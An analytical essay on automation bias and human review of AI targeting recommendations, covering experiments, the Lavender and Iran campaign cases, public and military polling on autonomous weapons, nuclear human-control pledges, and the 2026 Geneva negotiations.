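Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

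In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% for people with the most. They conclude that beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with more knowledge are better calibrated.

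This is plausible, but the figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A person who switched 16% of the time could have been worse at judging the advice than someone who switched 25%. The fall at the upper end of the AI background scale is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below a third of the maximum.

The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, getting 53% of the practice rounds right when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

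### Cadets against civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They call the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When they received advice in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. But the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

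The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably doesn't show strong distrust. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so rejecting it in 45% of all rounds would mean rejecting correct advice roughly nine times in ten. The figure seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

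It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but they were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. If skill is the reason, an army should train its reviewers in recognising targets as well as in AI.

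### Why a better machine gets less scrutiny

The experiment may make reviewers look more independent than they would be in a war, because every participant had to give an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who first sees a picture with a red box already labelled "rocket launcher" hasn't formed his own answer beforehand.

A human in the loop may also have less time to decide. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania in which people followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would follow faulty advice instead of overriding it. Tripling the odds would, for example, raise a 50% chance of following the advice to 75%. The participants were ordinary users, not officers, so the exact figures may not apply in a command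 post.

A more accurate machine can also be harder to oversee. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Suppose targeting software is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 100 a day. He will encounter a mistake about every ten days, so he gets almost no practice at finding them and may never learn that he missed one. The overseer's error rate, which is fixed in the off-switch game, may therefore rise as the machine improves.

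### Twenty seconds for each name

The most disputed case of nominal review is Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published claims about it from unnamed intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. The officers said they spent only seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man, even though the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. The Conversation reported that one source described spending 20 seconds on each target and being a "rubber stamp".

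The Israeli military denied that its review was so thin. It said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It also said it directs its strikes only at military targets.

Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the Israeli systems. A rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't show how long they took, and the accounts come from too few officers to show what the whole army did. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

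If the officers' account is right, the main problem was that they checked only whether each target was a man. Suppose Lavender lists 100 people, of whom 10 are not militants, and one of those 10 is a woman. That check would remove her but leave the other nine, so an analyst could do it perfectly and still miss 90% of the mistakes.

The number of names doesn't explain such a short check either. Another Israeli intelligence officer said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 26 people spent ten minutes on each name instead, they could finish in about 30 eight-hour days. A large army could probably find 26 analysts, although ten minutes may not be enough to establish who someone is, and the list would keep changing.

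If Kahn and colleagues are right instead, the most important human decision was where to set the threshold. A commander who lowers it slightly may add thousands of names in an afternoon. Even a careful analyst can then have much less influence over who dies than the person who set the threshold.

### One target every 86 seconds

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign called Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Department of War's *Hegseth Says 'Epic Fury' Goals in Iran Are 'Laser-Focused'* (2026). That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

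The figure of 86 seconds per target describes the pace of the whole force, not the time someone had to decide on each target, since many people can work on different targets at once. Working out the time per decision requires knowing how many teams there were. If 50 teams each handled an equal share, each would have 50 × 86 seconds, or about 72 minutes, per target. With 100 teams, it would be nearly two and a half hours.

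Many of the decisions also came long before the first strike. Caine spoke of hundreds of preplanned targets and said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning. One decision may have covered several targets on the same base.

AI sped up the work, though the pace alone doesn't prove that it replaced human judgment. American forces used Maven to help choose targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that Maven had earlier enabled a 20-person team to match the targeting work of 2,000 people in 2003. CSET also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, as saying that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Both of his statements can be true, but they don't show how much the person making the final decision was able to check.

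The later weeks of the war may deserve more attention than the first day. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) reports more than 11,000 targets struck by 28 March, an average of about 380 a day, or one every four minutes. This was slower than the first day's pace, but the preplanned targets must eventually have run out. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that Maven can review damage reports after an attack and produce new target lists within minutes. A target that Maven generated that morning may have received much less scrutiny than one that planners had studied for a year.

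Other campaigns have also hit targets quickly. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, notes that Israel claimed to have hit 1,600 targets in 24 hours in Lebanon in September 2024, and an average of about 478 a day in the first weeks of its campaign in Gaza.

### Nine-year-old data

On the first day of the Iran campaign, an American Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. RUSI's 2026 guest commentary *The Hour That Worked* says the strike killed at least 156 people, most of them children; Gupta gives a reported toll of 168. The American military's preliminary findings indicate that the strike relied on data about nine years old. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military compound.

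The commentary argues that AI had sped up targeting so much that nobody had time to check whether the data was still correct. This is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. Gupta reports that it is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target, and that a former senior defence official thought the site had probably been on American target lists for years. If so, planners may have had plenty of time to recheck the data and not done it.

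Time helps reviewers only if they use it to find new information. An officer with two minutes and last week's satellite picture would have been more likely to notice a playground than one with a month and the old file. For targets that stay on a list for years, the useful safeguard is to require someone to confirm the data shortly before the strike.

### Remove the approval or make it real

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). People who accept this disagree about what should follow from it.

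One answer is to drop approvals that protect nobody and put the human judgment somewhere else. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that policy should define appropriate human judgment across the whole engagement, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. The RUSI commentary also favours early decisions. It praises the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had chosen and tested the bombs for each target long beforehand. People made all the important choices in that attack, but few were left to the pilots.

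Removing the operator's approval is a good option for missile defence, where it may only delay the interceptors. It would also make clearer who decides. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the software effectively selects the targets. The weapon could still avoid the Pentagon's senior review, because it would count as attacking only targets the operator had selected. Without his approval, the army would have to treat the weapon as autonomous.

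The argument is much weaker for a building, which will still be there in an hour. If the review of such a target is too short, the army can usually lengthen it. The case for making human approval a real decision is therefore strongest where the attack can wait.

The reviewer needs enough time to examine the target. He also needs information that doesn't come from the machine's recommendation, such as a recent picture or a report from someone nearby. An explanation written by the software may not help, because simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite.

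Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse. In NATO operations, a country's commander can show a "red card" to keep his forces out of a strike that would break national rules. The RUSI commentary points out that the commander needs time to see the proposed target and the evidence for it. Procedures can also weaken a reviewer's authority. If an officer can approve with one click but has to write a page to refuse, he will probably refuse less often. Kahn and colleagues add that an army could order its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The commanders who gave that order would be at fault for the resulting mistakes, even if every reviewer was alert.

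### A Ranger's mistake

Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, begins his case for human judgment with his own error. In August 2009, his platoon had been fighting in the mountains for about 20 hours when intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers saw movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that every input agreed, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

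He thinks AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he would let a machine only inform the decision, not make it. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, but close combat on the ground depends on judging what people intend. A child crouching beside a road, for example, may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

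One objection is that Ramos's story shows human judgment failing. He was an experienced leader with air support and elite troops, and he still got it wrong. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised person who perceives accurately and understands rationally.

His story doesn't show that a machine would have done better alone. The snipers and machine gunners were watching the same mountainside and expected the same enemy, so they could easily make the same mistake. Software given only their reports would probably have reached the same conclusion. It could have helped if it had also had every Ranger's position and warned him that some of them were near the target. A reviewer needs that kind of disagreement, whether it comes from a machine or a person. The story therefore supports his proposal to let machines inform the decision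 better than it supports his claim that machines cannot learn to judge.

### How to tell whether a reviewer helps

Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks and 100 of them are wrong. The table compares three reviewers.

| Reviewer | Wrong attacks stopped | Right attacks stopped | Share of remaining attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |
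| Examines each target | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 4.5% |

The random reviewer refuses 100 attacks and the careful one refuses 105, so an army that reported only how often its officers refused could not tell the two reviewers apart. It would also need to know which recommendations were wrong.

A test of human review should also compare the careful reviewer with a higher certainty threshold in the software. Suppose he rejects 105 recommendations and stops 60 wrong attacks. The army could raise the threshold until the software discarded 105 recommendations without him. If this stopped 30 wrong attacks, the reviewer would be stopping 30 more than the threshold would. If it stopped 60, his review would delay attacks without stopping any more wrong ones than the threshold would.

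Exercises can measure how often officers catch a system's mistakes. With no weapons connected, testers can mix recommendations they know are wrong into an officer's queue, much as airport X-ray software adds false images of guns to pictures of luggage. The mistakes should be about as rare as in real use, because an officer who sees that half the recommendations are wrong will soon stop trusting them. If 1% are wrong, 10,000 reviews would include about 100 mistakes. Five officers who each reviewed 100 recommendations a day would finish in 20 working days.

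Some officers in the exercise should record their own decision before they see the software's recommendation, and others after. If those who see the recommendation first catch far fewer mistakes, the army can set the software to show it only after the officer has recorded a decision.

During a war, the army often won't know which targets were wrong until much later, but it can record how long each reviewer spent, what evidence he opened and what happened after he refused to approve an attack. If an officer approved 500 attacks without opening a single picture, the army has no reason to count his approval as a safeguard.

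## Who trusts such machines in practice: the public, soldiers and governments

Voters or soldiers could reject a reliable, well-supervised machine, or accept one that nobody has properly tested. In most polls, people reject a weapon that chooses for itself whom to kill, but their answers change a great deal with the wording, especially when the question mentions an enemy.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

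The best-known poll dates from late 2018, when the polling company Ipsos questioned 18,795 adults in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ipsos told them that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons "capable of independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention", then asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. As Ipsos reported in *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019), 61% opposed it, 22% supported it and 17% were not sure. Opposition was highest in Turkey, at 78%. India was the only country where supporters outnumbered opponents, by 50% to 37%, and Israelis split evenly, at 41% each. Ipsos repeated the question in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21 and again found 61% opposed, as it reported in *Global Survey Highlights Continued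 Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

A survey from January 2026 seems to show more acceptance. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, to rate six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Even so, its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89).

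Some people may have changed their minds since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the two questions are too different to show this. The later question described a defence against enemy units and didn't mention the United Nations or morality. The order of the countries also differs. In 2018, 72% of Germans and 54% of Britons opposed autonomous weapons, but in 2026 Britain was below the midpoint and Germany was not.

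The 2026 survey is more useful for showing which attitudes go with acceptance. People who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher tended to rate the six military uses 0.45 points higher on average. A similar difference in willingness to use military force went with ratings only 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to the average rating. It was associated with a lower rating for the fully autonomous weapon, but people's view of AI's benefits predicted that rating about four times as strongly.

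These are correlations, so they don't prove that one attitude causes the other. If people do judge weapons by how useful they find AI in general, a good translation app may make them more willing to accept an armed drone than any test of the drone would. That trust would be unwarranted, because the app's quality is not evidence that the drone can recognise a farmer.

People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some people may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have, though they could not test this with their survey.

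### "Not yet" and "always"

Several American polls coincided with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. For its *Flash Survey* (2026), Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February on behalf of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Of these, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

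At least 54% must have agreed with both statements (79 + 75 − 100), although the two have different implications. People who object because AI is "not yet" reliable should change their minds if the machines improve, as Amodei might, but people who want a human "always" to decide should not. Many people probably haven't had to choose between the two reasons, because they haven't yet been offered a reliable machine.

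Morning Consult ran another poll on 6–8 March, of 2,200 adults, for an advocacy group that supports safeguards on AI. The results in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) show how much depends on the wording:

| Question | For human control | For machine autonomy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should lethal force in war involve meaningful human judgment? | 75% | 11% | 14% |
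| Should the law or policy require that a human operator approve lethal force before an AI system can kill? | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| Should AI weapons ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a life in war? | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Support for autonomy more than doubles in the last row. The word "ever" may explain some of the increase, since a person can want human approval as a rule and still allow an exception. The pollsters also offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" to a yes-or-no question, which may have confused people.

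Both sponsors had an interest in the debate, but their results are similar to those of the older polls. Many people who oppose using the weapons still support research on them. In the February poll, 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them, 21% wanted it to develop and deploy them, and 13% opposed even the research.

### Agreement about machines, disagreement about who decides

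Americans were less united about the Pentagon dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) reports a survey of 1,541 registered voters conducted from 8 to 12 March. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Hegseth. Most Democrats (78%) sided with the company, and most Republicans (62%) with Hegseth.

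Yet in the February poll, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. The parties therefore seem to disagree less about whether a machine should need human approval to kill than about whether a company may require that approval in a contract. A Republican who wants a human to approve every attack can still think that the Pentagon, not a supplier, should make the rule.

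These opinions may not be very firm, since in February 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 22% chose an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were unsure. So people want a human in charge but have little confidence in the institutions that would employ that person.

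### If another country builds them first

In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit organisation, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Axios reported in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was believed to be developing such weapons.

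This is the reasoning of the two-state race, in which each side automates because the other may. It also suggests that public opposition does little to slow such a race, since it weakens in the situation each government says it is in. If the Chinese public reasons similarly, both governments could win approval for their own programmes by pointing to the other's.

The result applies to AI-enabled weapons in general, which may include drones whose operators choose every target. Supporting the development of a weapon also doesn't mean trusting it, since people may want it because other countries have it. In the February 2026 poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them.

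### Would fewer mistakes change people's minds?

Arkin's case rests on machines breaking the law less often than soldiers do, so it matters whether people would accept such machines. According to Jungherr and colleagues, earlier research found that some people oppose removing humans from these decisions out of moral conviction, while others' opposition depends on the results they expect.

In 2018, 61% of people surveyed opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them. Of the opponents, who could give more than one reason, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill, 54% that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 45% that they would suffer technical failures. Those who raised the first, moral objection were therefore about 40% of everyone surveyed (0.66 × 61%), and the other opponents were about 21%. If all of the other opponents but none of the moral objectors came to support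 a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, opposition would fall to roughly 40% and support would rise to roughly 43%.

The real fall could be smaller, because some of that 21% were worried about accountability, and a low error rate does not make it clearer who should answer for the remaining errors. It could also be larger, because people who say that a machine must never kill may reconsider if told that it would save their own soldiers or a village full of children.

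Experiments can test how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* reports that American experiments suggest support depends on the context. But it also notes that almost all existing experiments used American participants, and that the targets were often terrorists, which may have inflated approval. People who would let a drone attack a terrorist camp might not let it search a town for conscripts. The experiments are therefore evidence that opposition can weaken, but not of how much it would weaken in another country or war.

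### Officers want to know what the machine is

Soldiers have reasons both to welcome and to fear such machines. A robot may take a bullet meant for them, but a weapon may also fire on its own side, as Patriot batteries did when they shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko (2024), a US Army officer and researcher, summarizes his survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He explains that the military will draw its generals and admirals from this group, so they will help decide which machines to adopt. The officers generally questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-peer, a rival about as strong as the United States. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight.

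In October 2023, Lushenko also tested what makes such officers trust AI that helps leaders with strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary systems with different features so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) again found that technical, operational and oversight considerations together shaped the officers' trust. He describes the results as the first experimental evidence on how far military officers trust AI when a crisis escalates.

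This trust looks more careful than the public's, which seems to follow people's general opinion of AI. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment also paid more attention than civilians to whether the adviser had been tested. But some of the contrast between officers and the public comes from the methods. Lushenko gave officers a list of features, while Jungherr and colleagues measured people's general attitudes and gave them only a one-sentence description of each use. Civilians might also respond to specifications and oversight if they were told about them.

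Soldiers and civilians did not answer the same question about an autonomous weapon in any of these surveys, so the results can't show which group trusts such weapons more. The closest comparison comes from polling on the Pentagon dispute, in which 44% of voters from military families sided with Anthropic and 35% with Hegseth, compared with 47% and 31% of all voters. These differences are too small to mean much. If about one in seven of those questioned came from a military family, as in the March poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the margin of error for this group would be about seven percentage points.

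Lushenko warns that a military capability can underperform if its users don't trust it, for example because they take longer to approve targets. A commander would do better to show hesitant officers the machine's test results than to tell them to have more confidence in it, since officers whose trust depends on evidence have good reason to hesitate without any.

### Seven promises about nuclear weapons

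Governments' official positions are easier to find than how much they actually trust these machines. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. The table is based on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

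| State | Where it made the promise | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it makes of AI |
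| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| Russia | Report on the non-proliferation treaty, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgment, with strict oversight by the country's leaders |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024, and a white paper, November 2025 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and over all relevant weapon systems |
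| India | Statement to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control |
| Pakistan | Statement to the United Nations on military AI | Support for meaningful human control over nuclear use, which it urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse |

In November 2024 the leaders of two rival powers, Presidents Biden and Xi, jointly affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also discussed the risks of military AI. In May 2026 the Trump administration kept the American promise but worded it slightly differently.

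The promises differ in how much they cover. A leader who launched missiles because a program had mistaken sunlight for an attack would still keep the promise in the joint statement, because he made the decision himself. The American and French promises also cover the actions that inform the decision, which should include warning of an attack. Perimeter would probably satisfy most of these promises if, as recent accounts suggest, it leaves the launch to an officer in a bunker.

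States have no agreed definition of human control. In 2024 Russia opposed using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the law does not define it, while Pakistan supports the principle and uses that phrase. SIPRI also found little clarity about what states mean by a human in or on the loop. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks about how to apply or enforce their promises.

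Inspectors would also find the promises hard to verify. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recognises this problem with international limits on AI and recommends that states impose limits on themselves. A state with secure submarines has a selfish reason to respect such a limit on launching, but a weaker reason to limit software that only informs the decision. Each new program may help the analysts who use it, and a government might never notice when the president began to rely mostly on machines.

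### Orders to go faster

The American government has been far less cautious about other military uses. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a month after the nuclear promise, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Pentagon's January strategy had already set up a board to remove obstacles to AI, and in September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command.

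The orders are consistent with the nuclear promise, because an army can automate its drones while keeping its missiles under human control. They don't prove that officials trust the machines, since a government may deploy a weapon it doubts if it fears a rival's weapon more.

The difference may come from what a mistake would do to the government's own country. A mistaken nuclear launch could destroy the United States, whereas a drone that attacks the wrong lorry usually kills another country's civilians. If so, a government's willingness to use an autonomous drone is poor evidence that the drone is safe for the people it flies over.

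The government is also much more supportive of AI-controlled weapons than its voters, only 21% of whom favoured deploying them in February. But the polls give it little reason to slow down, since few people follow the subject and many may come to support such weapons if a rival is developing them.

### How Geneva arrived at "develop"

Most governments say they want international rules for these weapons. They have discussed the weapons under a convention that works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At the convention's 2021 review conference, Russia, the United States and others resisted, so the matter went back to a group of experts. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, the American delegation preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what international law requires and promote standards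 of responsible behaviour.

In September 2026 the experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding, A News reported. The German foreign ministry described the elements' two-tier approach to heise online (*Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*). States would ban fully autonomous weapons completely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions.

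Few armies want a weapon that nobody can control, so a ban limited to such weapons might forbid very little. The regulations would then matter more, but according to the report, the elements leave out traceability, predictability and reliability. Predictability is central to the ICRC's proposal. The elements also don't cover AI that selects targets for people to approve, such as the systems Israel used in Gaza. The definition excludes these systems because a program that only recommends targets doesn't attack anyone, but they may already influence more deaths than autonomous weapons do.

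In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution calling for negotiations. According to the ICRC, quoted by A News, the negotiations would be on an instrument. Such an instrument could permit some weapons and restrict others, though heise online reported in its headline that these states want a ban. No country has a veto in the committee, but its resolutions can't oblige anyone to negotiate.

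Seven countries then took the demand to the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted the conference to allow one year for a binding protocol. The campaigners counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the week.

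The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Russia also raised procedural objections that led to several formal meetings being cancelled, so the conference never carried out its regular review of the existing rules on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. The United States wanted the next round of talks to last five years. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that it chose the word "develop" for the mandate because some delegations would not accept "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The 128 member states agreed on the text after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

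### Why the opponents said no

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as opponents of new obligations argue, and nobody at the conference seems to have disputed this. An officer who sends a drone to attack civilians commits a crime whether or not a treaty mentions drones. But existing law doesn't limit how long a drone may search or require that someone be able to switch it off, so states that want such rules have to agree on them.

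A less principled reason, according to AP, is that the leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions. Both reasons may be sincere, since a government that thinks the law is adequate also benefits from avoiding further limits. A state that expects its rivals to cheat has another reason to refuse such limits.

A government's position on a treaty is therefore not reliable evidence of whether it trusts the machines. A country that can't afford autonomous weapons, for example, gives up little by voting to restrict them. Citizens of Russia and the United States, which both oppose a treaty, did not clearly share their governments' view in a 2018 Ipsos poll, although it was about using the weapons and not about a treaty. In Russia, 59% of respondents opposed their use and 18% supported it, while in the United States 52% were opposed and 24% in favor.

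### Two more years

Under the new mandate, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and on other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Governments will then decide by consensus, so the same three states could refuse again.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted one by the end of 2026. The campaigners called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate. Germany has said it would take part in negotiations on a binding protocol but could also support a different mandate if everyone agreed to it. Its openness to a different mandate makes a non-binding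 text in 2028 somewhat more likely.

Campaigners have also suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where Russia and the United States could not block them alone. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines took a similar route, in which willing states agreed on a treaty first and then pressed the rest. The seven countries could try the same with autonomous weapons, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it.
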